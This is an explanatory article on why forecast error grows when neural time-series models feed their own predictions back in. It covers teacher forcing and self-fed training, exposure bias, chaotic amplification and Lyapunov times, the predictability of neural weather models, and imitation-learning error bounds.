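# Compounding error in multi-step neural forecasting, and what training on a model's own predictions does about it

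## How a network forecasts many steps ahead, and two meanings of drift

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as a region's hourly electricity load or a shop's daily sales. Forecasting a time series means estimating its later values from its earlier ones. Many forecasters now use neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable parameters, called weights, that a training procedure sets so that the outputs match past data. Often the network forecasts only the next value. To reach further ahead, the forecaster feeds the network's own output back in as if it were a measurement and runs the network again. Any mistake in the first output is then part of the input for the second, and the forecast error usually grows with every step. This growth is commonly called compounding error, although part of it can have other causes.

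### From one step to many

A one-step model takes the recent past and returns an estimate of the next value. Write $x_t$ for the true value at step $t$, and put a hat on anything a model produced. If the model $f$ uses the last $m$ values, then

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = f(x_{t-m+1}, \ldots, x_t).$$

*Working with Sequences*, from the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes two ways to fit a growing past into an input of fixed size. A fixed window, as in the formula, drops everything older than $m$ steps. A recurrent network keeps a running summary of the past, called its hidden state, and updates it with each new value.

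Suppose the observations stop at step $t$ and someone wants the value five steps later. The one-step model would need $x_{t+4}$ as an input, and nobody has measured it yet. A rollout, or recursive forecast, fills the gap with predictions:

$$\hat{x}_{t+h} = f(z_{t+h-m}, \ldots, z_{t+h-1}), \qquad z_s = \begin{cases} x_s & \text{if } s \le t \\ \hat{x}_s & \text{if } s > t. \end{cases}$$

Here $h$ is the lead time, the number of steps past the last observation. A forecast's horizon is its largest lead time. A generated input is one that contains at least one prediction. From step $m+1$ onwards, the window contains only predictions.

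Each value of a noise-free sine wave can be computed exactly from the previous two with $x_t = 2\cos(\omega)\,x_{t-1} - x_{t-2}$, where $\omega$ is the angle the wave advances per step. In this example, $2\cos(\omega) = 1.9$, so one full cycle lasts about twenty steps, and training has produced a slightly wrong model, $\hat{x}_t = 1.8\,x_{t-1} - x_{t-2}$. The last two observations are 0 and then 1.

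| Lead time | Inputs, latest first | Forecast | True value | Error in the rollout | Error if the inputs were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (observed), 0 (observed) | 1.80 | 1.90 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 1.80 (generated), 1 (observed) | 2.24 | 2.61 | −0.37 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 2.24 (generated), 1.80 (generated) | 2.23 | 3.06 | −0.83 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 2.23 (generated), 2.24 (generated) | 1.78 | 3.20 | −1.42 | −0.31 |

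The last column holds the one-step error, the error the model makes when its inputs are true values. It stays modest. At lead time 2 the rollout's error of −0.37 has two parts: −0.19 is the fresh mistake of that step, and −0.18 is the first step's error of −0.10 after multiplication by the weight 1.8. Two steps later the forecast is already falling while the true wave is at its crest. (The error does not grow forever in this case. The rollout is itself a wave, with a cycle of about fourteen steps instead of twenty, so the two drift out of phase and back in again.)

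A direct forecast avoids generated inputs altogether. Wolff, Zackrone and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Horizon Forecasting*, set out two common versions. In one, the forecaster trains a separate model for each lead time,

$$\hat{x}_{t+h} = g_h(x_{t-m+1}, \ldots, x_t),$$

so that the model for hour 24 maps observations straight to hour 24. In the other, a single model returns the whole block $\hat{x}_{t+1}, \ldots, \hat{x}_{t+H}$ at once. Wolff and colleagues keep separate names for the two; what matters here is that neither feeds a prediction back. There are also mixtures. The method in *To See Far, Look Close* (2026) forecasts a block directly and then feeds that block back in to obtain the next one, so feedback happens once per block instead of once per step.

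### Choosing the inputs during training

Anyone who trains a model over several steps of a historical series has to choose what to feed it as the previous value from the second step on. This can be the true value, which is already known, or the model's own prediction of it.

With teacher forcing, every input is a true past value. *Professor Forcing* (2016) traces the term to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser. With free running, only the first step gets true inputs, and each later step gets the prediction from the step before. In *Flipped Classroom*, Teutsch and Mäder (2022) write teacher forcing as $\hat{y}^t = f(y^{t-1}, \theta, c^{t-1})$ and free running as $\hat{y}^t = f(\hat{y}^{t-1}, \theta, c^{t-1})$, where $\theta$ is the weights and $c$ is the hidden state. The equations differ only in the hat on $y^{t-1}$, which marks a predicted value. In both cases, training scores each output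 against the true value, called the target.

Teacher forcing adjusts the weights to shrink the values in the last column of the table above, and free running adjusts them to shrink the values in the column before it. A fixed-window model fitted by ordinary regression on observed windows is therefore also teacher-forced, even if nobody calls it that.

Teacher forcing is the usual choice because a free-running model predicts poorly early in training and so starts by learning from bad inputs. Teutsch and Mäder describe the resulting training as slow and unstable. But teacher forcing creates a mismatch between training on true inputs and running on generated ones, called exposure bias. Free running is one form of self-fed training, in which the model's own predictions serve as inputs and true values serve as targets.

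### Measuring the error

Let $e_i$ be the difference between the $i$-th forecast and the true value. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of $e_i^2$, and its square root (RMSE) is in the units of the data. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of $|e_i|$. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 have an MAE of 2 but an RMSE of about 2.6.

RMSE and MAE both scale with the data, so neither can be used to compare forecasts for a city with forecasts for a single house. Researchers therefore divide the error by a reference value, but they choose different ones. Teutsch and Mäder divide the RMSE by the standard deviation of the whole dataset, a measure of its spread. On that scale, always predicting the average scores about 1, so a model that scores about 1 does no better than a forecast that uses no recent data. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *A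 Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels*, divide the MAE by the mean load for one of their datasets. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) uses the peak instead. Percentage errors from these papers therefore can't be compared directly.

A model's fit to its training data is also not a reliable measure of forecast quality. The textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* distinguishes residuals, which come from one-step forecasts on the training data, from forecast errors, which come from the test data and can involve many steps.

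The most informative way to show multi-step forecast error is to plot average error against lead time. In an experiment in Dive into Deep Learning, a linear model with a window of four values forecasts a 1,000-step series made of a slow sine wave plus random noise. Its MSE is about 0.05 at both one and four steps ahead, roughly 0.07 at sixteen steps, and about 0.25 or somewhat more at sixty-four. Always forecasting the average would give an MSE equal to the variance of the series, about 0.49. At sixty-four steps, then, the model's error is about half that of always forecasting the average, and from the curve alone one would guess that small errors had compounded.

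The errors had not compounded. All four fitted weights were near 1/4, so the model forecasts roughly the average of the last four values. This is sensible for a single step with noisy data, because the exact two-lag rule, with weights near 2 and −1, would multiply the noise variance by five. Over many steps, however, the forecast stays near the current level while the wave moves away from it. The wave's movement over sixty-four steps accounts for 0.20 of the 0.25, and feeding forecasts back into the model damps errors. A rising error curve is therefore consistent with compounding but does not establish it.

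Part of the rise in error also comes from noise that no model can remove. Wolff and colleagues split the MSE at each lead time into irreducible noise, the model's squared bias and the variance that comes from a limited training sample. The noise term typically grows with lead time, so direct forecasts also get worse further ahead. Hertel and colleagues' Transformer outputs all 96 hours of a four-day load forecast at once, without feeding predictions back in. Its error still increases with lead time, but more slowly than that of Chronos-2, a large model pretrained on many other series. On the load of a whole German transmission area, Chronos-2 is the best of the tested models from two to six hours ahead and the Transformer is the best at long lead times, a change in ranking that a single average over the four days would hide.

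### Two kinds of drift

People say a forecast "drifts" in two different situations. Suppose a utility issues an hourly load forecast every day, and let $E(s, h)$ be the typical error, at lead time $h$, of forecasts issued around date $s$.

Horizon drift is the change in $E$ as $h$ grows within a single forecast, with hour 24 less accurate than hour 1. In *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*, a recurrent network forecasting electricity load in Texas has an MAE of 1.48% of peak load at 60 minutes, 1.70% at 6 hours and 3.76% at 24 hours. Test-period drift is the loss of accuracy at a fixed $h$ as $s$ moves away from the training data. If training ended in the spring, hour 1 of a December forecast may be less accurate than hour 1 of a June forecast because customers have since installed heat pumps or solar panels, and future load no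 longer relates to past load as it did in the training data.

Horizon drift is easy to see, but test-period drift is harder to detect because some months are harder to forecast than others. On 200 local feeder lines in Hertel and colleagues' benchmark, absolute errors are higher in winter, when load is generally higher. A difference in error between December and June could therefore be entirely seasonal.

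One way around this is to compare a frozen model, whose weights stay as they were at deployment, with a retrained model over the same months, so that the weather is the same for both. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) makes this comparison for a growing district-heating network in Munich. Eight forecasting setups were fitted on 2020 data and then frozen. Their average RMSE, as a share of mean load, was 20.0% in 2021, 19.6% in 2022, 22.9% in 2023 and 20.7% in 2024, with no steady rise. But the same setups with repeated refitting did better than the frozen ones by 4.4% in the first year, 9.9% in the second, 13.9% in the third and 18.4% in the fourth. The frozen models were falling further behind what was achievable, but year-to-year variation in their error had hidden this.

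### Restarting, retraining and self-fed training

Three different acts can all pass for "updating the model with new information", and the arguments about drift go wrong when they run together.

The first is restarting the forecast. When a new load reading arrives at one o'clock, the utility issues a new forecast that begins from it. Observed values replace generated ones in the input window, and every future hour is one step nearer. The weights don't change. The frozen models in the Munich comparison restarted in this way. Each new forecast used the observed history up to that moment, and only the weights dated from 2020.

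When the utility retrains the model, it fits the weights again using the observations gathered since the last training, so the rule that maps past values to future ones can change. How often to retrain is a separate decision from how often to forecast. Hertel and colleagues issue a new four-day forecast every hour and train new models every month, or 8,760 forecasts and twelve trainings a year. In *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) studies the retraining interval, varying it from continuous retraining to none.

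Self-fed training also changes the weights, but it needs no new observations. It can take place entirely before deployment, on the same historical data as teacher forcing, and differs only in the model's inputs during training. A model can therefore be trained on its own predictions and then left unchanged after deployment, or trained with teacher forcing and retrained every night.

Restarts are the most common source of confusion in published plots. The standard test procedure, which *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) calls rolling-origin evaluation, moves the starting point along the test period and makes a forecast from each position. If the starting point moves one step at a time and the plot shows only the first value of each forecast, every plotted value is a one-step forecast. The line may follow the data closely for a year, but it contains no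 information about horizon drift.

### What is in dispute

Researchers give three explanations for why error grows in a rollout. The first is amplification, in which the system being forecast may enlarge small differences, so that even a very good model's first error grows. The second is exposure bias, in which a model trained on true inputs performs badly on generated ones because they differ from its training data. The third is missing information. Once some of the recent values that a one-step model receives are predictions, those values may not be enough to determine what should come next. Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026), in *Exposure Bias as Epistemic Underidentification in Recursive Forecasting*, argue that the literature has usually framed recursive forecasting in terms of unfamiliar inputs, and that this account is incomplete unless it also includes missing information.

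Researchers disagree about the remedies as well as the causes. Direct forecasting avoids feeding predictions back into the model, but researchers dispute what a forecaster gives up by using it. Self-fed training keeps this feedback and tries to make the model handle it better, and researchers disagree about when this lowers the error at long lead times. Retraining during the test period targets test-period drift. It is an open question how much it helps with that drift and whether it also limits the growth of error within a single forecast.

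## First explanation: the system being forecast amplifies small errors

Every forecast starts from measurements that are slightly wrong. If the system amplifies small differences, this initial error grows over many steps. Sangiorgio, Dercole and Guariso (2021) argue in *Sensitivity of Chaotic Dynamics Prediction to Observation Noise* that even a perfect model, one that reproduces the system's rule exactly, could not prevent this growth. On this view, part of horizon drift comes from the system and the instruments, and better measurements can postpone that part but no training scheme can remove it.

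### The error recursion

Take the simplest case, in which the next value depends only on the current one. The true system follows $x_{t+1} = g(x_t)$ and the forecaster has a learned model $f$. Write $e_t = \hat{x}_t - x_t$ for the rollout's error. Adding and subtracting $f(x_t)$ gives

$$e_{t+1} = f(\hat{x}_t) - g(x_t) = \big[f(\hat{x}_t) - f(x_t)\big] + \big[f(x_t) - g(x_t)\big].$$

The last bracket is the one-step error, $\varepsilon_{t+1}$. The bracket before it compares the model's outputs for two nearby inputs, and for a small $e_t$ it is roughly the slope of $f$ at $x_t$ times $e_t$. Call that slope $a_t$. Then

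$$e_{t+1} \approx a_t\, e_t + \varepsilon_{t+1},$$

or in words, the new error equals the amplification times the old error, plus a fresh one-step error. (A negative slope also flips the error's sign, so only the size of $a_t$ matters for growth.)

Suppose the first input is exact, the one-step error is always 0.01, and the amplification is a constant $a$. After $n$ steps the error is $0.01\,(1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{n-1})$.

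| Lead time | Error with $a = 0.8$ | Error with $a = 1.0$ | Error with $a = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.05 | 0.074 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.049 | 0.20 | 1.87 |
| 40 | 0.050 | 0.40 | 73.4 |

When each step multiplies the existing error by 0.8, the total levels off at 0.05. At 1.0 the error grows linearly, and at 1.2 it grows exponentially. Errors therefore don't always compound exponentially, although this is often claimed. The three models in the table are equally accurate one step ahead, so you could not distinguish them with a one-step test.

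Even the straight line is a pessimistic estimate, because it is correct only if every mistake has the same sign. If the signs are random and independent, the mistakes partly cancel. With an amplification of 1.0, the typical error after 20 steps is then about $0.01\sqrt{20} \approx 0.045$ instead of 0.20.

There is some evidence that the system affects compounding error more than the forecaster's choices do. Lambert and Pister (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, varied the system, the data collection and the model training in control problems, using simulated and real data. The system's dynamics had the strongest influence on the size and shape of the error curve.

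Most systems need more than one number to describe their state, and then a single slope is not enough. The Jacobian replaces it. This is a table of sensitivities, in which the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in output $i$ per unit of small change in input $j$. Cai and Lin (2026), in *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud*, derive the recursion in this form for neural weather models:

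$$\mathbf{e}_t \approx (\mathbf{J}_g + \mathbf{J}_\varepsilon)\,\mathbf{e}_{t-1} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_t.$$

Here $\mathbf{J}_g$ is the Jacobian of the true system and $\mathbf{J}_\varepsilon$ is the Jacobian of the model's error, $f - g$. Unrolled over $n$ steps, the formula multiplies each one-step error by the matrices of all the steps that come after it. The same products appear when a training procedure computes gradients through a long rollout, which is why gradients can explode in chaotic systems. A matrix can stretch an error in one direction while shrinking it in another. For the slightly wrong sine-wave model in the previous section, the matrix does neither in the long run, which is why that rollout's error could come back down.

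The two Jacobians add up to the model's own Jacobian. A rollout therefore amplifies errors at the model's rate, which matches the system's rate only if the model has the right slopes as well as the right values. Small one-step errors don't guarantee the right slopes. An error function such as $0.01\sin(100x)$ never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 1, which is enough to raise an amplification factor from 0.8 to 1.8 at some points.

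### Chaos and the price of a longer forecast

In a chaotic system, values stay within a fixed range, yet tiny differences between two starting points grow exponentially on average. The logistic map, a one-line model of population growth, is a standard example:

$$y_{t+1} = 3.7\, y_t (1 - y_t).$$

Its amplification changes from step to step. It is 0 at $y = 0.5$, where the curve is flat, and about 3 at $y = 0.9$. The Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ is the long-run average of the logarithm of the amplification. (With several variables, it is the average growth rate in the fastest-growing direction.) A small initial error $\delta_0$ grows to roughly $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$ after $t$ steps.

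The Lyapunov time, $1/\lambda$, is the time a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. *Forecasting of noisy chaotic systems with deep neural networks* (Sangiorgio, Dercole and Guariso, 2021) gives a Lyapunov time of 2.83 steps for this logistic map, so a small error grows by an average factor of 1.42 per step. For a ten-dimensional version of the Hénon map, another textbook chaotic system, the Lyapunov time is 15.87 steps.

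If the forecast stops being useful when its error reaches $\Delta$, it lasts for

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

Cutting the initial error tenfold extends the forecast by $\ln(10)/\lambda$, or about 2.3 Lyapunov times. This is 6.5 more steps for the logistic map, 36.5 for the ten-dimensional one, and 3.3 days for a system whose errors double every day. Each further extension of the same length requires another tenfold cut in the initial error.

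The equations behind real series aren't known, so researchers estimate the exponent from data. For hourly ozone concentrations in the Italian town of Chiavenna, Sangiorgio and colleagues looked for similar 24-hour windows and measured how quickly the values after them separated. They estimated an exponent of 0.057 per hour, which gives a Lyapunov time of about 17.5 hours. Such estimates are less reliable than those computed from known equations, because measurement noise also makes the values separate.

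### Why the error stops growing

Exponential growth lasts only while the error is small. The logistic map never leaves the interval from 0 to 1, so a forecast that follows the same rule can't be wrong by more than 1. Eventually the forecast and the true trajectory behave like unrelated draws from the same distribution. The variance of their difference is then the sum of their variances, so the MSE settles at twice the variance of the series.

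That is double the MSE of always forecasting the average. The $R^2$ score makes the comparison easy to read:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{variance}}.$$

A perfect forecast scores 1, the constant average scores 0, and a realistic but unrelated trajectory scores −1.

The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of all the outcomes still possible given the observations. A few steps ahead, those outcomes lie close together. Far enough ahead, the observations no longer narrow them down, and their mean approaches the long-run average of the series (or the average for that season and hour, if the series has such cycles). This complicates comparisons at long lead times, because a model can lower its mean squared error by producing a flatter forecast, without predicting the outcome any better.

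### Measurement noise against imperfect learning

Sangiorgio and colleagues generated their data from four known chaotic maps, so they could separate the rollout error caused by noisy starting values from the error caused by a badly learned rule. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the signal's, and trained new networks at each noise level. They then ran the true equations forward from the same noisy starting values as a competing forecast. The true equations have no learning error, so all the error in that forecast came from the noise.

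The table shows how many steps ahead, converted from Lyapunov times, $R^2$ stayed above 0.5 for the logistic map. The one-step network is an ordinary feed-forward network run as a rollout. The free-running network is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common type of recurrent network.

| Noise | True equations | One-step network | Free-running network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | 18 | at least 20 |
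| 0.5% | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| 1% | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 5% | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Even with only 0.5% noise, replacing the learned network with the true equations did not lengthen the forecast. The same held, to within a step or two, for the other maps at most noise levels. Raising the noise from 0.5% to 5% shortened the forecast by six steps, close to the 6.5 expected from the Lyapunov time. Without noise, the one-step network's forecast lasted six steps longer than with 0.5% noise, so by the same arithmetic, its learning error shortened the forecast roughly as much as 0.06% noise would.

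The free-running network did beat the true equations, which suggests that training can help, but it improved the forecast more as a hedge than by extending the range of precise prediction. At 1% noise, its average $R^2$ over the 20 steps was 0.57, against 0.24 for the equations, yet its forecast stayed above the 0.5 threshold for only one more step. Most of the advantage came later, when the equations produced a realistic trajectory unrelated to the real one, while the network kept its score above zero.

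These maps are easy to learn because they follow one short rule and there are 35,000 training points. A network trained on three years of daily sales could have a much larger learning error, which would make noise matter less by comparison.

### How far ahead weather is predictable

A forecaster with good enough instruments could in principle predict the logistic map to any lead time, but this may not be possible for the atmosphere. Very small errors grow fastest in small features such as storm clouds, which change within hours, and then spread to larger weather systems. Each further tenfold cut in the initial error therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the cuts added four days, then two, then one and so on, the total gain would never exceed eight days. Several of the papers below use "butterfly effect" only for this accelerating growth, not for ordinary chaos.

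In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) tested for the butterfly effect by starting several forecasts from almost identical states. In ICON, a conventional physics-based model, they set the starting differences to 0.1% of the usual uncertainty in today's initial conditions. At the finest resolution, the variance of the wind across the forecasts grew by about five orders of magnitude in twelve hours. After two days it settled into slower exponential growth, doubling about once a day. In longer runs at coarser resolutions, reducing the starting differences steadily extended the useful range of the forecasts until the differences were about 10% of today's uncertainty. Further reductions helped less and less, and the range reached a limit at about 12 to 13 days.

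None of the six neural weather models in the study reproduced this consistently. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, errors grew at the same rate however small the starting difference, which would imply that weather has no predictability limit. GraphCast and GenCast did show faster early growth, but it was numerical noise spread across the globe instead of being concentrated where it was raining. The fast growth in FourCastNet 2 and NeuralGCM disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on a CPU instead of a GPU. All six models reproduced the slower growth of ordinary-sized errors well, and this is the growth that limits forecasts today.

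The experiments started from a single date, 26 June 2021, and were compared with another simulation because the real atmosphere cannot be rerun. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) used the same date to test four newer models that generate many possible forecasts by design. In all four, errors moved from smaller to larger scales over time, as they should. There is less evidence on fast early growth, because at scales of around 400 km three of the models started with differences already near saturation. Only the ensemble version of NeuralGCM started with differences small enough to have room to grow, and they did not grow as expected.

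A network can miss the fastest error growth and still forecast well. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace both to coarse training data. They trained twelve networks of identical design on a simulated system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks that received only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, learned a system whose Lyapunov exponent was about one-eighth of the true value. Their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times better than those of networks trained on everything. In the recursion, leaving out the fast variables lowers the amplification, but the learned rule retains their average effect.

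The same pattern appears in Pangu-Weather, which comes as four networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one on its own, useful skill lasted 9.3 days with the 24-hour network and only 2.0 days with the 1-hour network, whose small errors also grew much faster. This comparison is less clean than the simulated one because the 1-hour network takes 24 times as many steps, each of which adds new errors, and because it generated more small-scale variation than the real data contain. Still, the simulated system suggests that amplification depends on which variables and time steps the forecaster chooses to model, rather than being a fixed property of the weather.

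Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the two-week limit. They kept GraphCast's weights fixed and adjusted the initial conditions until its rollout best matched the weather that followed. For 732 start times in 2020, the adjustments cut the mean squared error at ten days by 86% on average, or roughly 63% in RMSE terms. In a subset of 61 cases fitted over 32 days, forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns kept useful skill for 27.5 days. They argue that the atmosphere must be at least this predictable at large scales, and that fast small-scale errors may affect those scales only weakly.

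These are hindcasts, because the procedure needs the weather it is "forecasting". Amplification also makes the result less surprising. In a model whose errors double about once a day, a tiny change at the start has a large effect three weeks later, so an optimizer given the actual weather can greatly improve the forecast with small adjustments to the starting conditions. Part of the improvement came from cancelling GraphCast's own errors. With the same adjusted starting conditions, Pangu-Weather's error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, though some of the gap may arise because Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted input. The 21% gain still suggests that the adjustments corrected real errors in the initial conditions. It is much weaker evidence for a month of predictability, and nobody has yet found such starting conditions without using the later weather.

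### What amplification by the system cannot explain

An accurate model of a chaotic system loses track of the true trajectory but keeps producing plausible values, whereas some neural rollouts eventually produce implausible ones. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine neural weather models for two simulated years and recorded when the global extremes of a variable began to grow exponentially. For air temperature near the ground, this happened after 8 days in FourCastNet, 76 in GenCast and 360 in GraphCast. It did not happen within 730 days in Aurora, Pangu-Weather or SFNO, a model that works with wave patterns on the sphere.

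All nine models learned from the same reconstruction of past weather, and the real atmosphere's temperatures stay within bounds. The atmosphere's own amplification therefore can't account for a gap between 8 days and more than 730. In GraphCast and AIFS, the European weather centre's model, the trouble began with excess energy at small scales and then spread to larger ones. When Lehmann and colleagues added random noise to the inputs, GraphCast's error grew exponentially early on, while the errors of Aurora, SFNO and Pangu-Weather settled at a constant level. (Staying bounded is not the same as being right. Pangu-Weather's temperatures lost their seasonal cycle after about six months.)

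The recursion still describes a blow-up, but the amplification comes from the model's error. Suppose the true system shrinks every value by 1% per step and the learned model enlarges it by 1%. If both start at 1, the error after one step is only 0.02, but after 500 steps the true value is below 0.01 and the rollout has reached about 145. Nothing in the true system makes this error level off, because the rollout has left the range in which the true system operates. It has probably also left the range of the training data, and Cai and Lin argue that this shift in the inputs is the main cause of error growth in neural weather models.

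## Second explanation: the model meets inputs it never trained on

Training fits a network to the correct outputs only near the inputs in the training data. Elsewhere, the output depends on how the fitted function extrapolates. In a rollout, a one-step model soon receives histories that contain its own errors, and these histories may combine values in ways that never occurred in the training data. If the model is less accurate on such inputs, its next error is larger than the one-step error would suggest, and the following input is even further from the training data.

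A different grouping of the rollout's error separates this effect from amplification by the system. With $g$ for the system's true rule and $f$ for the learned model, as before,

$$e_{t+1} = \big[g(\hat{x}_t) - g(x_t)\big] + \big[f(\hat{x}_t) - g(\hat{x}_t)\big].$$

The left-hand bracket is the effect of the system's own rule on an existing error. The right-hand bracket is the model's mistake at the generated input. Suppose this mistake is typically 0.01 on true inputs. If it is also 0.01 on generated inputs, exposure bias contributes nothing, however fast the total error grows. If it is 0.03 on generated inputs, exposure bias accounts for the extra 0.02.

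### Origins in text generation

The usual references for exposure bias are two papers on networks that write text one word at a time. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) warned that an early mistake can lead such a network into situations unlike any in its teacher-forced training, and that it then makes more mistakes. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named this mismatch exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*.

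Both papers attribute the accumulation of errors to the mismatch, and later authors often treat the two as the same. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation*, distinguish them and call the accumulation "error propagation". Either can occur without the other. In a chaotic system, errors in the starting state grow even if the model is perfect and makes no mistakes on any input. A model can also perform poorly on generated inputs without errors building up, if the system damps them strongly enough.

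The mismatch did the most visible damage in a speech experiment by Bengio and colleagues. A network assigned one of 180 sound labels to each short frame of a recording, using the sound and the previous label. The teacher-forced network got 15.0% of frames wrong when given the true previous label and 46.0% wrong when given its own. A network trained entirely with its own previous labels as input got 34.6% wrong with true labels and 35.8% wrong with its own. (The figures with true labels come from the validation set and the others from the test set, so the comparison is approximate.) The same label usually lasts for several frames, and Bengio and colleagues suspect that the teacher-forced network relied on the previous label and neglected the sound. An hourly load model could fail in the same way, by relying on the last reading and giving too little weight to the temperature.

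But better results from self-fed training don't prove that the mismatch was the problem. In an image-captioning experiment, replacing some of the true input words with the model's own raised a standard score for overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6. Replacing them with random words raised it to 29.2, although random words don't resemble the model's mistakes. In a sentence-parsing experiment, Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether self-fed training had reduced the mismatch or only overfitting.

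### Linear and quadratic growth

The mathematical case for exposure bias comes from imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. If a network learns to steer from recordings of a human driver, a small mistake can put the car somewhere the driver never went, and the network has no example of how to get back. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total error from such mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length.

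*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result. Suppose the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, and the learner's action differs from the expert's in a fraction $e$ of the states that the expert visits. The chance of a mistake somewhere in $T$ steps is then at most $eT$. A mistake can add at most 1 to the loss at each of the $T$ steps, so the learner's expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most $eT^2$.

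Now suppose the learner errs in a fraction $e$ of the states that it visits itself. The extra cost is then at most $ueT$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the cost simply counts wrong actions, $u$ is 1 and the limit is $eT$. With $e = 0.01$:

| Steps | Limit $eT^2$ | Mistakes if the learner never recovers | Limit $eT$ |
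|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 10.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 37.2 | 1 |

The third column is based on a 1% chance of a first mistake at each step and only mistakes after that. Over 100 steps, a learner that is 99% accurate on the expert's states could make 37 mistakes on average, compared with one for a learner that is 99% accurate on the states it reaches itself. The limit of 100 is no use as a prediction here, because a learner can't make more than 100 mistakes in 100 steps.

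These are totals over the whole task. A total that grows as $T^2$ corresponds to error that rises linearly with lead time, and a total that grows as $T$ corresponds to constant error.

The comparison also overstates the advantage of training on visited states, because the two values of $e$ need not be equal. In the speech experiment, the network trained on its own labels had an error rate of about 35%, while the teacher-forced one had 15% on true inputs. Self-fed training still did better, but by much less than comparing $eT$ with $eT^2$ at the same $e$ would suggest. The linear limit also depends on being able to recover from a mistake. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, as when a car drives off a cliff road, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the limit is quadratic again.

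Quadratic growth doesn't even require unfamiliar inputs. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example by Matti Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2e)^{T+1}}{4e} + \frac{1}{2},$$

or about 29 for $e = 0.01$ and $T = 100$. The same formula describes a model whose only job is to repeat the previous symbol of a sequence that is either all zeros or all ones. After one slip it repeats the wrong symbol, correctly by its own rule, until it slips again. Both symbols are common in the training data, so it never receives an unfamiliar input. It simply has an amplification of 1.

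### From drivers to time series

Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015), in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*, applied the argument to forecasting. The model corresponds to the learner, and its prediction is both its action and its next state. The recorded series corresponds to the expert because it contains the correct value for every time step. Their method, Data as Demonstrator, adds the model's predictions to the training inputs and uses the recorded values as targets.

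The limits change for forecasting, though, because forecast errors are not capped at 1. *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification*, by Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues, gives a limit of the same form as the error recursion with constant amplification. This limit grows exponentially if the amplification is above 1, so the worst case for numerical forecasts is much worse than quadratic.

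One of their examples makes it hard to treat exposure bias and amplification as rival causes. They fitted a linear model to the recorded position of a toy slot car. With one-step training, the model enlarged errors by 1.22% per step in its least stable direction, and its typical error was 0.0125 at 50 steps and 0.54 at 300. After training on its own predictions, the model shrank errors by 0.14% per step, and its error at 300 steps was 0.029. A linear model responds to an error the same way everywhere, so its response cannot suddenly get worse far from the training data. The one-step training data had left that response slightly wrong everywhere, and the resulting error grew large over 300 steps.

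A recorded series is also a weaker expert than a human driver, who can say what to do from wherever the car has ended up. The series contains only what followed the true value, not what would have followed the predicted one. Ranzato and colleagues give the example "I took a long walk". A model that has left out "long" and already written "walk" would learn to write "walk" again, because that is the fifth word of the original. In physics the predicted state may be impossible, such as a pendulum whose string has changed length, and then no true next value exists. Data as Demonstrator is guaranteed only an error close to that of the best available model on all the inputs collected. If similar inputs have conflicting targets, even that model has a large error, so the guarantee does little to limit the error.

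### When training on true inputs is enough

The $eT^2$ limit is a worst case, and for over a decade researchers widely took it as a fundamental weakness of learning from recordings alone. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic growth disappears under four conditions. The expert always acts the same way in the same state, the set of candidate models includes the expert's exact rule, the learner uses the same weights at every step, and training minimizes the logarithmic loss, which penalizes the learner for giving a low probability to the expert's action. With $N$ candidate models and $n$ recorded runs, the extra cost is then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

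$$8T\,\frac{\log(2N/\delta)}{n}.$$

This is linear in $T$, without any training on the learner's own states.

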